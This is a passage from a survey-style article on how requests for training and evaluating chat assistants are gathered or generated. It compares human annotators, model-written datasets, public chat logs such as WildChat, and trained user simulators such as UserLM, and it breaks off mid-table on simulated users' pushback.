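Annotators are more useful where logs have gaps. GPT-3's logs contained few instructions, so OpenAI could not have obtained enough of them by sampling more conversations. About 16% of PRISM participants had never used a language model as far as they knew, so no log would contain their requests. Developers can also pay annotators to write requests on subjects that people prefer to keep out of shared logs. Weighting cannot correct the share of a type of request that is missing from the data, but it can once annotators add examples. Developers still can't tell from those examples how common the type is in real use.

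Annotators also tend to cover only what someone thinks to ask for. InstructGPT's labellers were free to invent almost any task but apparently wrote very little that was sensitive, whereas PRISM participants readily discussed abortion and war when the researchers invited controversy. OpenAI also had labellers write prompts based on applications for access. This was a sensible way to find needs missing from the logs, because it started from what applicants wanted to do. But the labellers saw only a vague description of each use and had to make up details that the applicant would have known.

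## Requests written by models

Paying people to write requests and answers is slow and expensive, so from 2022 researchers increasingly had language models write both. Large public logs of people's conversations with assistants appeared soon afterwards, so researchers could compare generated requests with real ones.

### Expanding a few examples

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round, GPT-3 received eight instructions, six by people and two from its own earlier output, and continued the list with new ones. For each new instruction, it then wrote an answer and any input the task needed, such as a paragraph to summarise. A program dropped instructions whose wording overlapped heavily with existing ones. This produced 52,445 instructions averaging 15.9 words. One of the researchers checked a sample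 of 200 and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable answer.

When GPT-3 generated inputs for a grammatical error detection task, it usually wrote sentences without errors. Wang and colleagues noticed this and solved it by having the model choose the label first, such as "incorrect", and then write a sentence to match.

Stanford researchers used the same method with a stronger OpenAI model to create training data for Alpaca (2023), and also ended up with about 52,000 instructions. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) added lists of topics and instruction types to make adversarial requests more varied. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with texts that people had published on the web and had a model write the request that each text would answer.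 These requests fit their answers well, but real users have to write theirs without having seen the answer.

### Making a request harder

Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), rewrites existing requests. ChatGPT reworked Alpaca's 52,000 instructions over four rounds, which yielded 250,000. An invented request shows how one step works:

1. The starting request is "Give me a recipe for lentil soup."
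2. A program picks one of six operations at random. Five make the request harder: adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding material such as code or a table. The sixth replaces the request with a rarer one from the same field. Suppose the program picks the constraint.
3. ChatGPT receives the request and an instruction to make it "a bit harder to handle" for AI systems. It may add only 10 to 20 words, and people must still be able to understand the result.
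4. ChatGPT returns "Give me a recipe for lentil soup, using only ingredients that keep for months in a cupboard without refrigeration."
5. ChatGPT answers the new request. If the rewrite adds nothing, or if the answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, the program discards the rewrite and keeps the old request for the next round.

The new request is harder than the old one but just as clear, because none of the six operations makes a request vaguer or leaves out something the assistant needs. A real cook with the same problem might write "lentil soup but ive got nothing fresh in", and the assistant would have to work out what that rules out. The check in step 5 also tends to remove requests that ChatGPT refused or could not answer, which probably include most hostile requests and some of the hardest tasks.

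One of the demonstrations that *WizardLM* gives the model turns "Shell scp file" into a complete question with the command the user tried, the error message and the only open port. The longer version gives the assistant a well-defined technical problem, so it doesn't have to guess what went wrong with the file transfer.

### Models in the user's role

UltraChat, a 2023 dataset, consists of conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, one of which plays the user. Magpie, from 2024, prompts a chat model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, without a role or a starting request. Chat models learn from text in which this marker precedes each user message, so the model continues with a plausible user message, which it can then answer in a separate step. These messages probably resemble the requests in the model's post-training data more than they resemble requests from the public.

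Persona prompting varies the requests by telling the model who is asking, such as a retired nurse or a student with a deadline. *From Real to Synthetic* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a source text and a motive. The model reads a web page, invents someone who might read it and a reason for that person to consult an assistant, and then writes the request in that role. In one example, the model reads a page about thyroid tests and invents a medical researcher who is developing a diagnostic tool. The request names the laboratory method to use and repeats the page's criticism of the current test.

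Zhu and colleagues scored every request on seven criteria and dropped those that met fewer than three, because such requests tend to be unclear or ambiguous. They selected a million of the remaining requests for a dataset called SynthQuestions. Because of this filter, the dataset lacks some of the difficulty of interacting with real users.

### WildChat and other public logs

To build the WildChat dataset, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree to have their chats collected and then confirm that the chats could be published. Between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024, the service collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About 53% of the turns were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. The dataset has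 since grown to about 4.7 million conversations.

Zhao and colleagues expect people in IT to be over-represented because of the site, along with members of the Reddit forums where people shared the link. Anonymity may also have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own name. After the United States, Russia (15.6%) and China (10.0%) had the most users. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in either country at the time, so many of these users may have come because they had no direct access.

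In a sample of English conversations, the researchers' classifier labelled 61.9% of opening messages as creative writing or help with writing and only 6.7% as coding, though they suggest that such a crowd might ask many coding questions.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) found that 10.8% of English prompts with at least 20 words in the larger release asked for a story. Of those, 43.5% were explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat. The 275,635 story prompts came from 14,404 addresses. Three-quarters of these addresses sent six or fewer, so the busiest quarter must have sent at least three-quarters of the total.

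About 75% of these prompts were also near-copies, sharing at least half of their three-word sequences with another story prompt, usually because someone had changed a character or plot detail and tried again. People mostly did this in a new conversation, so counting conversations overstates the number of separate needs.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large as the first WildChat release. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected it from April to August 2023 on a free website where visitors could chat with 25 models or compare two. Their paper, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, describes most visitors as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) likewise treats the conversations as evaluation sessions. Someone who sends a riddle to see which model solves it doesn't need the answer, so many of the human messages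 in this log are not real requests in the strict sense. Zheng and colleagues also found that two of their 20 topic groups contained many messages built from the same template, which scripts may have sent.

ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post on a website. They presumably posted conversations they found impressive or funny more often than routine ones.

### What the published comparisons measure

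Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with five other datasets. In their figures below, the number after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much message lengths vary. A flagged turn is one that OpenAI's moderation software marked as toxic.

| Dataset | Source of requests | Turns per conversation | Tokens per user message | English turns | Flagged user turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
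| Alpaca | Model | 1.00 | 20 ± 15 | All | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Expert writers | 1.00 | 110 ± 261 | All | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced writers | 2.34 | 33 ± 70 | 56% | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | Shared chats | 3.51 | 94 ± 626 | 92% | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Public website | 2.02 | 70 ± 143 | 78% | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Public website | 2.54 | 296 ± 1,609 | 53% | 6.05% |

The average WildChat message is 15 times as long as the average Alpaca instruction. The standard deviation of WildChat's message lengths is more than five times their mean, so a small number of very long messages must raise the average a good deal, making it a poor estimate of a typical message's length. Alpaca's instructions are short and similar in length.

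Some of these figures differ from those in other papers. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues count 65. The two teams used different language detectors, and Zhao and colleagues counted only languages with more than 100 user prompts. Zheng and colleagues also report unsafe content in 5% of conversations, compared with 3.08% of user turns in the table. Their figure is higher because one flagged message from either side flags the whole conversation. The 3.08% figure comes from a sample of only 1,000 examples.

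The measured rate of toxicity also depends on the classifier. OpenAI's software flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user turns and a second program, Detoxify, flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Despite this disagreement, Alpaca clearly contains almost no toxic messages. Most of WildChat's flagged user turns (88.5%) were sexual, so the rate is poor evidence of attacks on the assistant.

None of these comparisons measured emotional content directly. Detoxify flagged insults in 2.8% of WildChat and 0.3% of Alpaca, but an insult may come from a character in a story rather than an irritated user.

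A comparison by Zhu and colleagues covers more of the generated datasets. Their lexical diversity score is higher the longer a text goes before its words start to repeat.

| Dataset | Source of requests | Turns per conversation | Tokens per turn | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Public website | 2.52 | 519 | 86.6 |
| ShareGPT | Shared chats | 3.42 | 335 | 59.9 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Public website | 2.01 | 248 | 59.9 |
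| SynthQuestions | Model | 1 | 802 | 77.2 |
| UltraChat | Model | 3.16 | 364 | 73.9 |
| Alpaca | Model | 1 | 74 | 64.1 |
| Evol-Instruct | Model | 1 | 475 | 60.2 |

Zhu and colleagues take the 802 tokens per turn as a sign that their requests are complex. However, their figure of 74 for Alpaca is far above the 20 tokens in the first table and close to the 84 for requests and answers combined. The column therefore seems to include answers, so it can't show which requests are longest.

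Lexical diversity doesn't separate human from generated data either. WildChat has the highest score, but ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M score lower than all four generated datasets in the table.

Zhao and colleagues tested coverage by training copies of one small model on the opening messages of different datasets and measuring how well each copy predicted the messages in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT better than any other copy except those trained on those two datasets, and it came close to the best result on Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers also mapped 10,000 messages from each dataset by meaning, and WildChat covered almost all the area the others covered and some they did not. Requests like the generated ones thus seem to occur in real use, but some real requests have no generated counterpart, and weighting the generated requests cannot supply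 them.

### Harder tasks, clearer requests

In *WizardLM*, ChatGPT scored the rewritten requests as more difficult and complex than the real ones in ShareGPT, and the scores rose with each round of rewriting. This is weak evidence that generated requests are harder, because ChatGPT had written them under instructions to make them harder.

Zhu and colleagues found a larger gap with a different judge, Llama 3 70B. About 29,000 of 690,000 requests from mostly human sources, or 4%, met all seven of their criteria, compared with 45% of their unfiltered generated requests. The generating model was given requests with full marks as examples, so its high scores are unsurprising. The first criterion is whether a request asks for a specific output, so a vague message loses a point even if an assistant would find it hard to handle. The scale therefore partly measures clarity, and a request with a high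 score can still have low interaction difficulty.

Real requests vary much more in this respect. One WildChat user wrote "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" without asking anything. Another asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed and in the next message asked for code for a web page that splits bills. Others described technical problems in detail that only a specialist would follow.

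*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar range in more than 24,000 conversations with assistants that can search the web. The users' prompts averaged 57 words and covered the range of two sets of expert-written test questions, which averaged 16 and 103 words.

People who build tests often remove easy and vague messages because these hardly distinguish one model from another. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score prompts by how useful they would be as test questions. Users preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's in 52% of comparisons on 50 high-scoring prompts, but in only 22% on 50 low-scoring ones.

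Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) selected 1,024 hard tasks from WildChat for *WildBench*. They removed messages of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens, conversations of more than five turns, toxic conversations, near-duplicates and anything not in English, and kept only the last conversation from each device. They then had three models rate each task's difficulty and dropped those that all three rated easy or very easy. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, in roughly the same mix of categories as WildChat. Finally, reviewers used GPT-4 Turbo's summaries to help them remove nonsensical tasks.

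WildBench scores correlate closely with users' votes on hard prompts in Chatbot Arena, at up to 0.98 for the top models. But like other sets of selected prompts, WildBench can't show how often an assistant fails in use. It resembles WildChat mainly in its mix of task categories, since its filters removed greetings, many short messages and most hostile requests.

### Real users are not always more varied

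Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found that a real log can be less varied than a synthetic dataset. They had a model list lasting facts about each user, such as an occupation or a preference for bullet points, and measured how much these lists differed between users. An unfiltered sample of WildChat, the real log, scored 0.656. Three synthetic datasets scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706, so two of the three were more varied than WildChat. Many WildChat users discussed only code or left after a few chats.

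The researchers then selected 5,000 WildChat users, partly for their diversity, and this group scored 0.737. Selecting for diversity would probably raise the synthetic scores too. The log's advantage is that it contains enough people to choose from. The measure describes the users, not their requests, so it doesn't contradict the finding that WildChat's requests cover a wider range.

Real users were also harder to describe correctly. Annotators judged an additional 22% of the extracted facts problematic when the facts came from real conversations. Over half of the problematic facts were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. In another case, the model credited the user with five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter. Synthetic users usually have a written profile, and their messages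 are probably more likely to reveal it.

Part of the difference may come from the WildChat log. Zhang and colleagues treated each internet address as one user, but Deshmukh and colleagues found that the log's addresses don't reliably identify individuals. A list of facts about one user may therefore describe several people.

### Is it the requests or the answers?

If an assistant trained on real requests does better than one trained on generated requests, the answers in the training data may be the reason. In *WildChat-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) tested the effect of the answers by keeping the requests the same. They had more than 50 open models answer WildChat's prompts, then trained six copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 250,000 conversations with answers from a different model. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares an assistant's answers with those of a reference model, the copies'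 scores ranged from 13.4 to 41.0. On MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, they ranged only from 0.29 to 0.33.

Zhu and colleagues instead varied the requests and kept the answering model the same. They took 100,000 requests from each of four generated datasets, had Llama 3 70B write five answers to each, and used a scoring model to choose the best and worst for preference training. The trained assistant's AlpacaEval win rate was 33.8% with SynthQuestions and between 28.5% and 28.9% with the other three. The requests therefore matter too, though the gap of about 5 points is much smaller than the 28 points in Feuer and Hegde's experiment. The comparison is rough because the training methods differed. The assistant's first round of training had also used SynthQuestions, which may have favoured that dataset.

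*WizardLM* comes closer to comparing real and generated requests. It trained a model on 70,000 Evol-Instruct requests with answers from ChatGPT and compared it with Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. Human judges favoured the model trained on generated requests by 12.4 percentage points on a new test set and by 3.8 on Vicuna's own 80 questions. The new set had a larger share of difficult requests than earlier tests, which suited a model trained on difficult requests. Neither result shows how the models would handle a vague opening message or a user who changes their mind.

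Open training recipes often combine real users' requests with requests written by models. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, includes WildChat conversations alongside prompts for mathematics, coding and precise instructions that a model wrote using personas. Leaving out WildChat lowered performance slightly on most tests and most noticeably on AlpacaEval. But this removed both the requests and their answers, so it doesn't show which of the two had helped.

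Feuer and Hegde's own 2025 recipe, RE-WILD, contains 246,750 WildChat conversations with new answers from Qwen2.5 72B, 99,800 examples from a knowledge test's training data and 20,000 algebra problems that a model wrote using personas. About two-thirds of the examples start from messages that people sent to a chatbot. RE-WILD beat the Tülu 3 mix on average across nine tests with 40% as many examples, but here too both the requests and the answers differed. Feuer and Hegde kept the users' later messages unchanged, so a user may complain about a mistake that the new answer doesn't contain.

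Most of these comparisons rely on AlpacaEval, whose own 805 requests don't come from real users, according to Lin and colleagues. Many are simple and clear, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" An assistant could get much better or worse at handling vague messages with little effect on its score.

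## A model trained to write like real users

An ordinary assistant model that plays the user tends to write clear, complete and polite messages, because its training rewarded that kind of text. In October 2025, Naous and colleagues released UserLM-8b and UserLM-1b, which have 8 billion and 1 billion parameters and were trained to write the user's side of real conversations.

### Flipping a conversation

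Developers usually train an assistant to predict the assistant's messages in example conversations. UserLM learned to predict the user's messages, with the assistant's answers only as context. Suppose a user asks "how long do i boil eggs", reads the answer, writes "no i mean for potato salad", reads the second answer and leaves. This invented conversation would become three training examples:

1. GPT-4o reads the whole conversation and summarises the user's aim in general terms, such as getting advice on cooking eggs. From this summary, the model learns to write the opening question.
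2. From the summary, the opening question and the first answer, it learns to write the correction about potato salad.
3. From the summary and the whole conversation, it learns to produce a marker that means the user has left.

The summary lets a tester steer the simulator towards a task, and it is general because the simulator would just repeat a fully detailed one. The end marker matters because real users usually leave without comment. Logs don't record whether they left satisfied or gave up, so the model learns when users stop but not why.

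The conversations came from WildChat. One template accounted for as many as 81,196 of the 478,498 English conversations, so Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicates. They then split the rest by user so that no one would appear in both the training and test data. The training set contained 343,951 conversations, which yielded about 1.05 million examples. Wu and Khatua write in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* that they spent about a month on synthetic data for their own simulator before switching to real users' responses.

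Naous and colleagues started from base models, which have had no post-training. When they started from the assistant version of an 8B model instead of its base version, the result was less like a user. An AI-text detector scored its messages 57% human on average, compared with 80% for the model trained from the base version. It also copied more words from the summary. Naous and colleagues suggest that this is because assistants learn largely from synthetic text, which is far from how users write, while base models learn from mostly human text. The model trained from the assistant version did keep to its task slightly more often (97.8% compared with 94.7%) and stay in the user's role slightly more often (95.5% compared with 94.0%).

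A preliminary experiment by Mehri and colleagues is consistent with this. On writing tasks, the base version of the small model Qwen3.5-4B behaved more like real users than the assistant version did, although neither had been trained to simulate users.

### Predicting the next word

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

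where P is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, so lower is better. Naous and colleagues measured perplexity on users' messages from unseen WildChat conversations and from PRISM. They also tested USP-8b, a simulator that *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) had introduced. It works from profiles of users and learned from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

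| Model, given the summary | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 21.4 | 36.3 |
| USP-8b | 21.8 | 30.2 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.3 | 7.4 |

UserLM's advantage on PRISM is the stronger evidence, because it wasn't trained on any PRISM data. The summaries explain part of the low scores, since GPT-4o wrote them after reading the whole conversation. Without them, UserLM-8b's perplexity on PRISM was 14.9, still well below the other models' scores. But perplexity only measures how well a model predicts the next message when a person wrote the user's earlier ones. It doesn't show whether a simulator stays realistic when it builds on its own messages.

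### Six tests of behaviour

Naous and colleagues therefore had the simulators write messages, and compared these with PRISM participants' messages where they could.

| Test | UserLM-8b | USP-8b | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique words in opening messages | 94.55% | 94.37% | 74.42% | 94.01% |
| Overlap with the summary's words (lower is better) | 2.69% | 6.33% | 7.68% | 1.68% |
| Predicting when the user leaves (0 to 100) | 63.5 | 21.3 | 1.4 | – |
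| Detector's score for human writing | 80.2% | 77.7% | 3.3% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 94.0% | 98.1% | 38.9% | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 94.7% | 97.6% | 71.0% | – |

The first row is based on how few words pairs of opening messages share. The second is meant to capture gradual disclosure. It rewards messages that repeat little of the summary, as happens when a user reveals a need bit by bit in their own words, but an off-topic message would also score well. The score for leaving combines the share of predicted endings that were right with the share of real endings that the model predicted. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation.

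In the role test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer in about 61% of cases. In the last test, the assistant suggested a different subject, and GPT-4o accepted more often than UserLM did. There is no figure for real users on either test. Some real users would guess the answer or change the subject, so a simulator that scores near 100% isn't necessarily realistic.

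The people in the table were PRISM's paid participants, so they are also simulated users to some extent, and the study's two-message minimum affected when they left. The detector processed only opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens, which are much longer than the average PRISM prompt.

*Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) reports a less favourable result. A model judge scored how authentic each simulator's next message seemed, without seeing what the real user had written. It gave GPT-4o 89.7, USP 79.2 and UserLM 50.1. Such a judge may rate tidy writing as authentic, but USP also learned from real users and scored much higher than UserLM. UserLM scored only 44.9 for how well its messages fitted the conversation, so some were probably irrelevant.

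A better assistant isn't reliably a better simulator, but the evidence doesn't support Naous and colleagues' stronger conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker assistant, stayed in the user's role 80.2% of the time, about twice as often as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored better on three of the six tests. Larger assistants also did better in some of Mehri and colleagues' comparisons. GPT-5.4 behaved more like real users than its two smaller versions, and the Gemma and gpt-oss models improved with size, though Llama's 8B model did better than its 70B model.

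### Why GPT-4o's score fell

The most quoted result for UserLM is that GPT-4o's success rate as an assistant fell from 74.6% when GPT-4o simulated the user to 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues gave each simulator 65 tasks, either mathematics word problems or short Python programs, and ran ten conversations per task. A conversation counted as a success if any of the assistant's answers was correct.

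Naous and colleagues call the lower figure a more realistic estimate, but no people did the same tasks, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A low score can also come from a bad simulator. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate on customer-service tasks was 15 and 16 points lower with two small Qwen models that had no simulator training than with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found that, on similar tasks, the success rate with UserLM differed from the rate with people by 39 points.

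The results by subject suggest what happened in the UserLM test.

| | Maths, GPT-4o as user | Maths, UserLM-8b | Coding, GPT-4o as user | Coding, UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's success | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |
| Task information passed on | 97.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Conversations with added demands | 0.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% | 45.5% |

The averages imply that about 20 of the 65 tasks were mathematics, and that these tasks account for roughly 12 of the 17 points. The mathematics problems contained only necessary information, and UserLM left out almost a quarter of it. An assistant can't work out a train's speed, for example, if the user never mentions the distance. Real users forget things too, but someone who needs the answer has a reason to supply the missing number when the result looks wrong.

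In coding, the two simulators passed on similar amounts of information, and the gap was only 7 points. This gap is probably a better guide to the effect of UserLM's wording and pace, but it doesn't isolate that effect. UserLM often added requirements, such as a particular function name, so a correct program could fail a test that expected a different name.

The experiment's settings also made UserLM vaguer. The researchers discarded any message over 25 words, because long messages tended to give away the whole problem, and they blocked the end marker. They did not apply these limits when GPT-4o played the user. They also gave UserLM the full task description here, although it had trained on general summaries.

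### What broader comparisons find

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had already tested role-played users on a larger scale. They gave nine models the first message and answer from each of 2,000 English WildChat conversations and asked them to write the user's next message or end the conversation. Twelve people had written 50 prompts for this task, of which 46 worked. The researchers compared the results with the real messages on 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style. The match was poor, and the choice of prompt affected it more than the choice of model. The match was better when the user's opening message resembled a model's writing. Results in Chinese and Russian were similar.

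A poor match doesn't prove that a message is unrealistic, because many replies could plausibly follow the same answer. When Ivey and colleagues had another 12 people do the same task, those people matched the real users' wording, meaning and style no better than the models did. They were closer in grammar and clearly better at judging when the user would leave. The models continued the conversation 87% to 99% of the time and predicted endings worse than chance.

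Later studies avoid this problem by comparing the overall mix of behaviour. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user spent at least four turns on one task. Seven simulators then talked to GPT-4o mini about the same tasks. The table shows results for UserLM and the three models that played "a human user" without a more specific persona. In the last two columns, 0 means the simulator's mix is identical to the real one.

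| User | Words per conversation | Lexical diversity | Difference in feedback | Difference in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 59.0 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 418 | 112.4 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 153.4 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 112.6 | 27.6 | 57.9 |

The role-played users wrote two to four times as much as real users, praised the assistant more, expressed joy more often and revealed more about their supposed relationships, past and plans. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 made about a fifth as many language errors as real users, but GPT-5.2 made slightly more, so a lack of errors is no longer a reliable sign of a simulator.

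UserLM was closest to real users in its feedback and personal details, but it wrote too little and repeated itself. Its openings differed from one another about as much as people's do, but its vocabulary across whole conversations was much less varied. Liu and colleagues kept the 25-word limit, which partly explains the short messages. Of all the simulators, UserLM was also the worst at matching how real users' emotions varied by subject. Real users, for example, expressed sadness more often when they wanted a song or poem than when they wanted a brand name. UserLM's good scores may be inflated because it was trained on WildChat.

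Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. They sorted their descriptions of users' behaviour into 500 groups, then compared P(c), the share of real conversations in group c, with Q(c), the simulator's share. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) · log(P(c) / Q(c)).

It is large when real users often do something that the simulator rarely does. Swapping P and Q catches behaviour that the simulator overproduces. The Jensen–Shannon divergence covers both faults by comparing each mix with their average, M:

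JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Mehri and colleagues also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals, to see how much divergence to expect by chance.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion, another trained simulator | 0.247 | 0.531 |
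| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |

No simulator came near the level of other real users. UserLM did best of the simulators on writing, but the test conversations overlap with its training data. With every simulator, a simple classifier could tell real from simulated users by their descriptions at least 90.9% of the time.

Across these studies, role-played users tend to be wordier and friendlier than real ones, volunteer more information and leave less readily. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user in coding conversations, it lacked real users' terse, businesslike orders and added greetings, thanks and farewells. It reproduced some friction, such as rejecting a solution or asking for another. Most of these differences affect interaction difficulty and emotional content. We can learn little from these studies about task difficulty, because the simulators received tasks from real conversations, or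 about hostility, which the studies did not measure separately.

### Mixing simulators and copying real users

If two simulators leave out different behaviour, a mixture should cover more of what real users do. Mehri and colleagues tested this by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Compared with the better of the two alone, mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced divergence from 0.246 to 0.226 on coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 on writing. Adding UserLM to Gemini helped slightly on writing and made coding slightly worse. Mixing helps little when models share the same habits, and many of the 24 simulators behaved similarly.

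Another approach gives the simulator a profile of a real person. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to turn WildChat users' conversations into 7,275 profiles. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as leaving out full stops or asking for more examples when dissatisfied, usually with quotations that show how far to take the habit. In tests on 600 conversations, the researchers removed any quotations that came from the conversation being simulated.

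A GPT-4o judge compared each simulated user with the real one on five aspects of behaviour. Profiles raised the average match from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without profiles, which raised both averages. On the other four aspects, which include writing style and how the user shares information, the match rose from about 7% to 33%. Writing style remained the hardest to match, at 26%. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both sides of the conversation and judged the result. There is also no figure for how well a second real conversation by the same person would match the first.

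Quotations help because models tend to exaggerate bare instructions. When a test script described a customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was upset. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect with invented personas. Given a persona suited to the task, GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 words per conversation instead of 659, and the mix of personal details it gave moved even further from that of real users. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), quoting real messages in profiles made the wording of 11 of 12 models more like real users', but did not consistently improve how the simulators gave feedback.

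Zhu, Tan and colleagues also used the profiles for simulated airline and retail customers. The agent's success rate fell by just over 3 points on average, but the change ranged from a fall of 15.5 to a rise of 7.3, depending on which model played the customer. In one conversation, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed" without saying which two, and the agent cancelled four. The omission resembles those of UserLM, which left numbers out of the mathematics problems.

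Zhu, Tan and colleagues had no results from people on these tasks, but Kantharuban and Mueller later compared the method with 483 human conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With GPT-5.4 mini as the customer, the agent's success rate differed from that figure by 9 points without profiles and 5 points with them. But profiles increased the error from 21 points to 31 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and from 21 to 35 with Llama 3.1 8B. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, which also derives instructions from recorded conversations, clearly improved on the plain model only with Gemini. Making a simulator write more like a person can therefore make its test results less accurate.

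Newer trained simulators may do better on both counts. The 9-billion-parameter model in *MIMESIS* learned from real conversations and from users' own accounts of why they wrote each message. On the RealUserSim measure, it scored 13.4 points higher than Claude Opus 5, the best of the ordinary assistants tested. In the customer-service comparison by Phan and colleagues, the agent's success rate with every trained simulator was within 10.3 points of its rate with people, while the gap was at least 14.9 points for every model without such training.

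## How simulated users react to answers

A simulator can match real users' overall behaviour and still react to the wrong things, for example by accepting bad answers and objecting to good ones. Tests and training that use whole conversations depend on these reactions, because each one changes what the assistant has to do next.

### Pushback after a challenge

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested whether simulated users disagree when real users would. Pushback here means doubting, disputing or rejecting what the assistant wrote, or insisting on one's own position. Huang took WildChat conversations in which the user stated a position and the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed it. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, or a marker for no reply. A model judge then labelled the real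 and simulated messages without knowing which were which.

Real users should push back more after a challenge than after an endorsement. For real and simulated users separately, the change is

Δ = P(pushback | challenge) − P(pushback | endorsement),

and the stance gap is

D = Δ_simulated − Δ_real.

In the 1,777 conversations where both the real and the simulated user replied, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, a difference of 12.3 percentage points. Luna, the simulated user, pushed back 27.1% of the time after both, a difference of zero. D, the simulated difference minus the real one, is therefore about −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to −0.08.

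Luna pushes back too often, at 27.1% on average compared with about 14.4% for real users. A separate error is that its rate doesn't change with the assistant's stance. If Luna pushed back half as often after both kinds of answer, its average would be close to that of real users, but D would still be −0.12.

Huang also tested four other simulators, including three Claude models that were tested on only 200 conversations. Each pair of figures gives the pushback rate after a challenge and after an endorsement. The last column is the simulator's average rate minus that of real users, in percentage points.

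| Simulator | Simulated users | Real users | D | Error in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% / 27.1% | 20.5% / 8.2% | −0.12 | +12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% / 25.6% | 19.7% / 7.9% | −0.04 | +15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% / 33.0% | 21.4% / 9.4% | +0.05 | +26.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% / 23.6% | 21.2% / 9.4% | +0.08 | +18.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% / 7.1% | 21.2% / 9.4% | −0.05 | −5.0 |

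Sonnet's sensitivity is much closer to that of real users than Luna's is, but its level of pushback is the least realistic. Haiku's level is the most realistic, and it is the only one that pushes back too little.

### Disputing what is false

Huang then had a model judge whether the assistant's position was correct. This analysis was unplanned, but it explains much of Luna's behaviour.

| Assistant's answer | Real users' pushback | Luna's pushback |
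|---|---|---|
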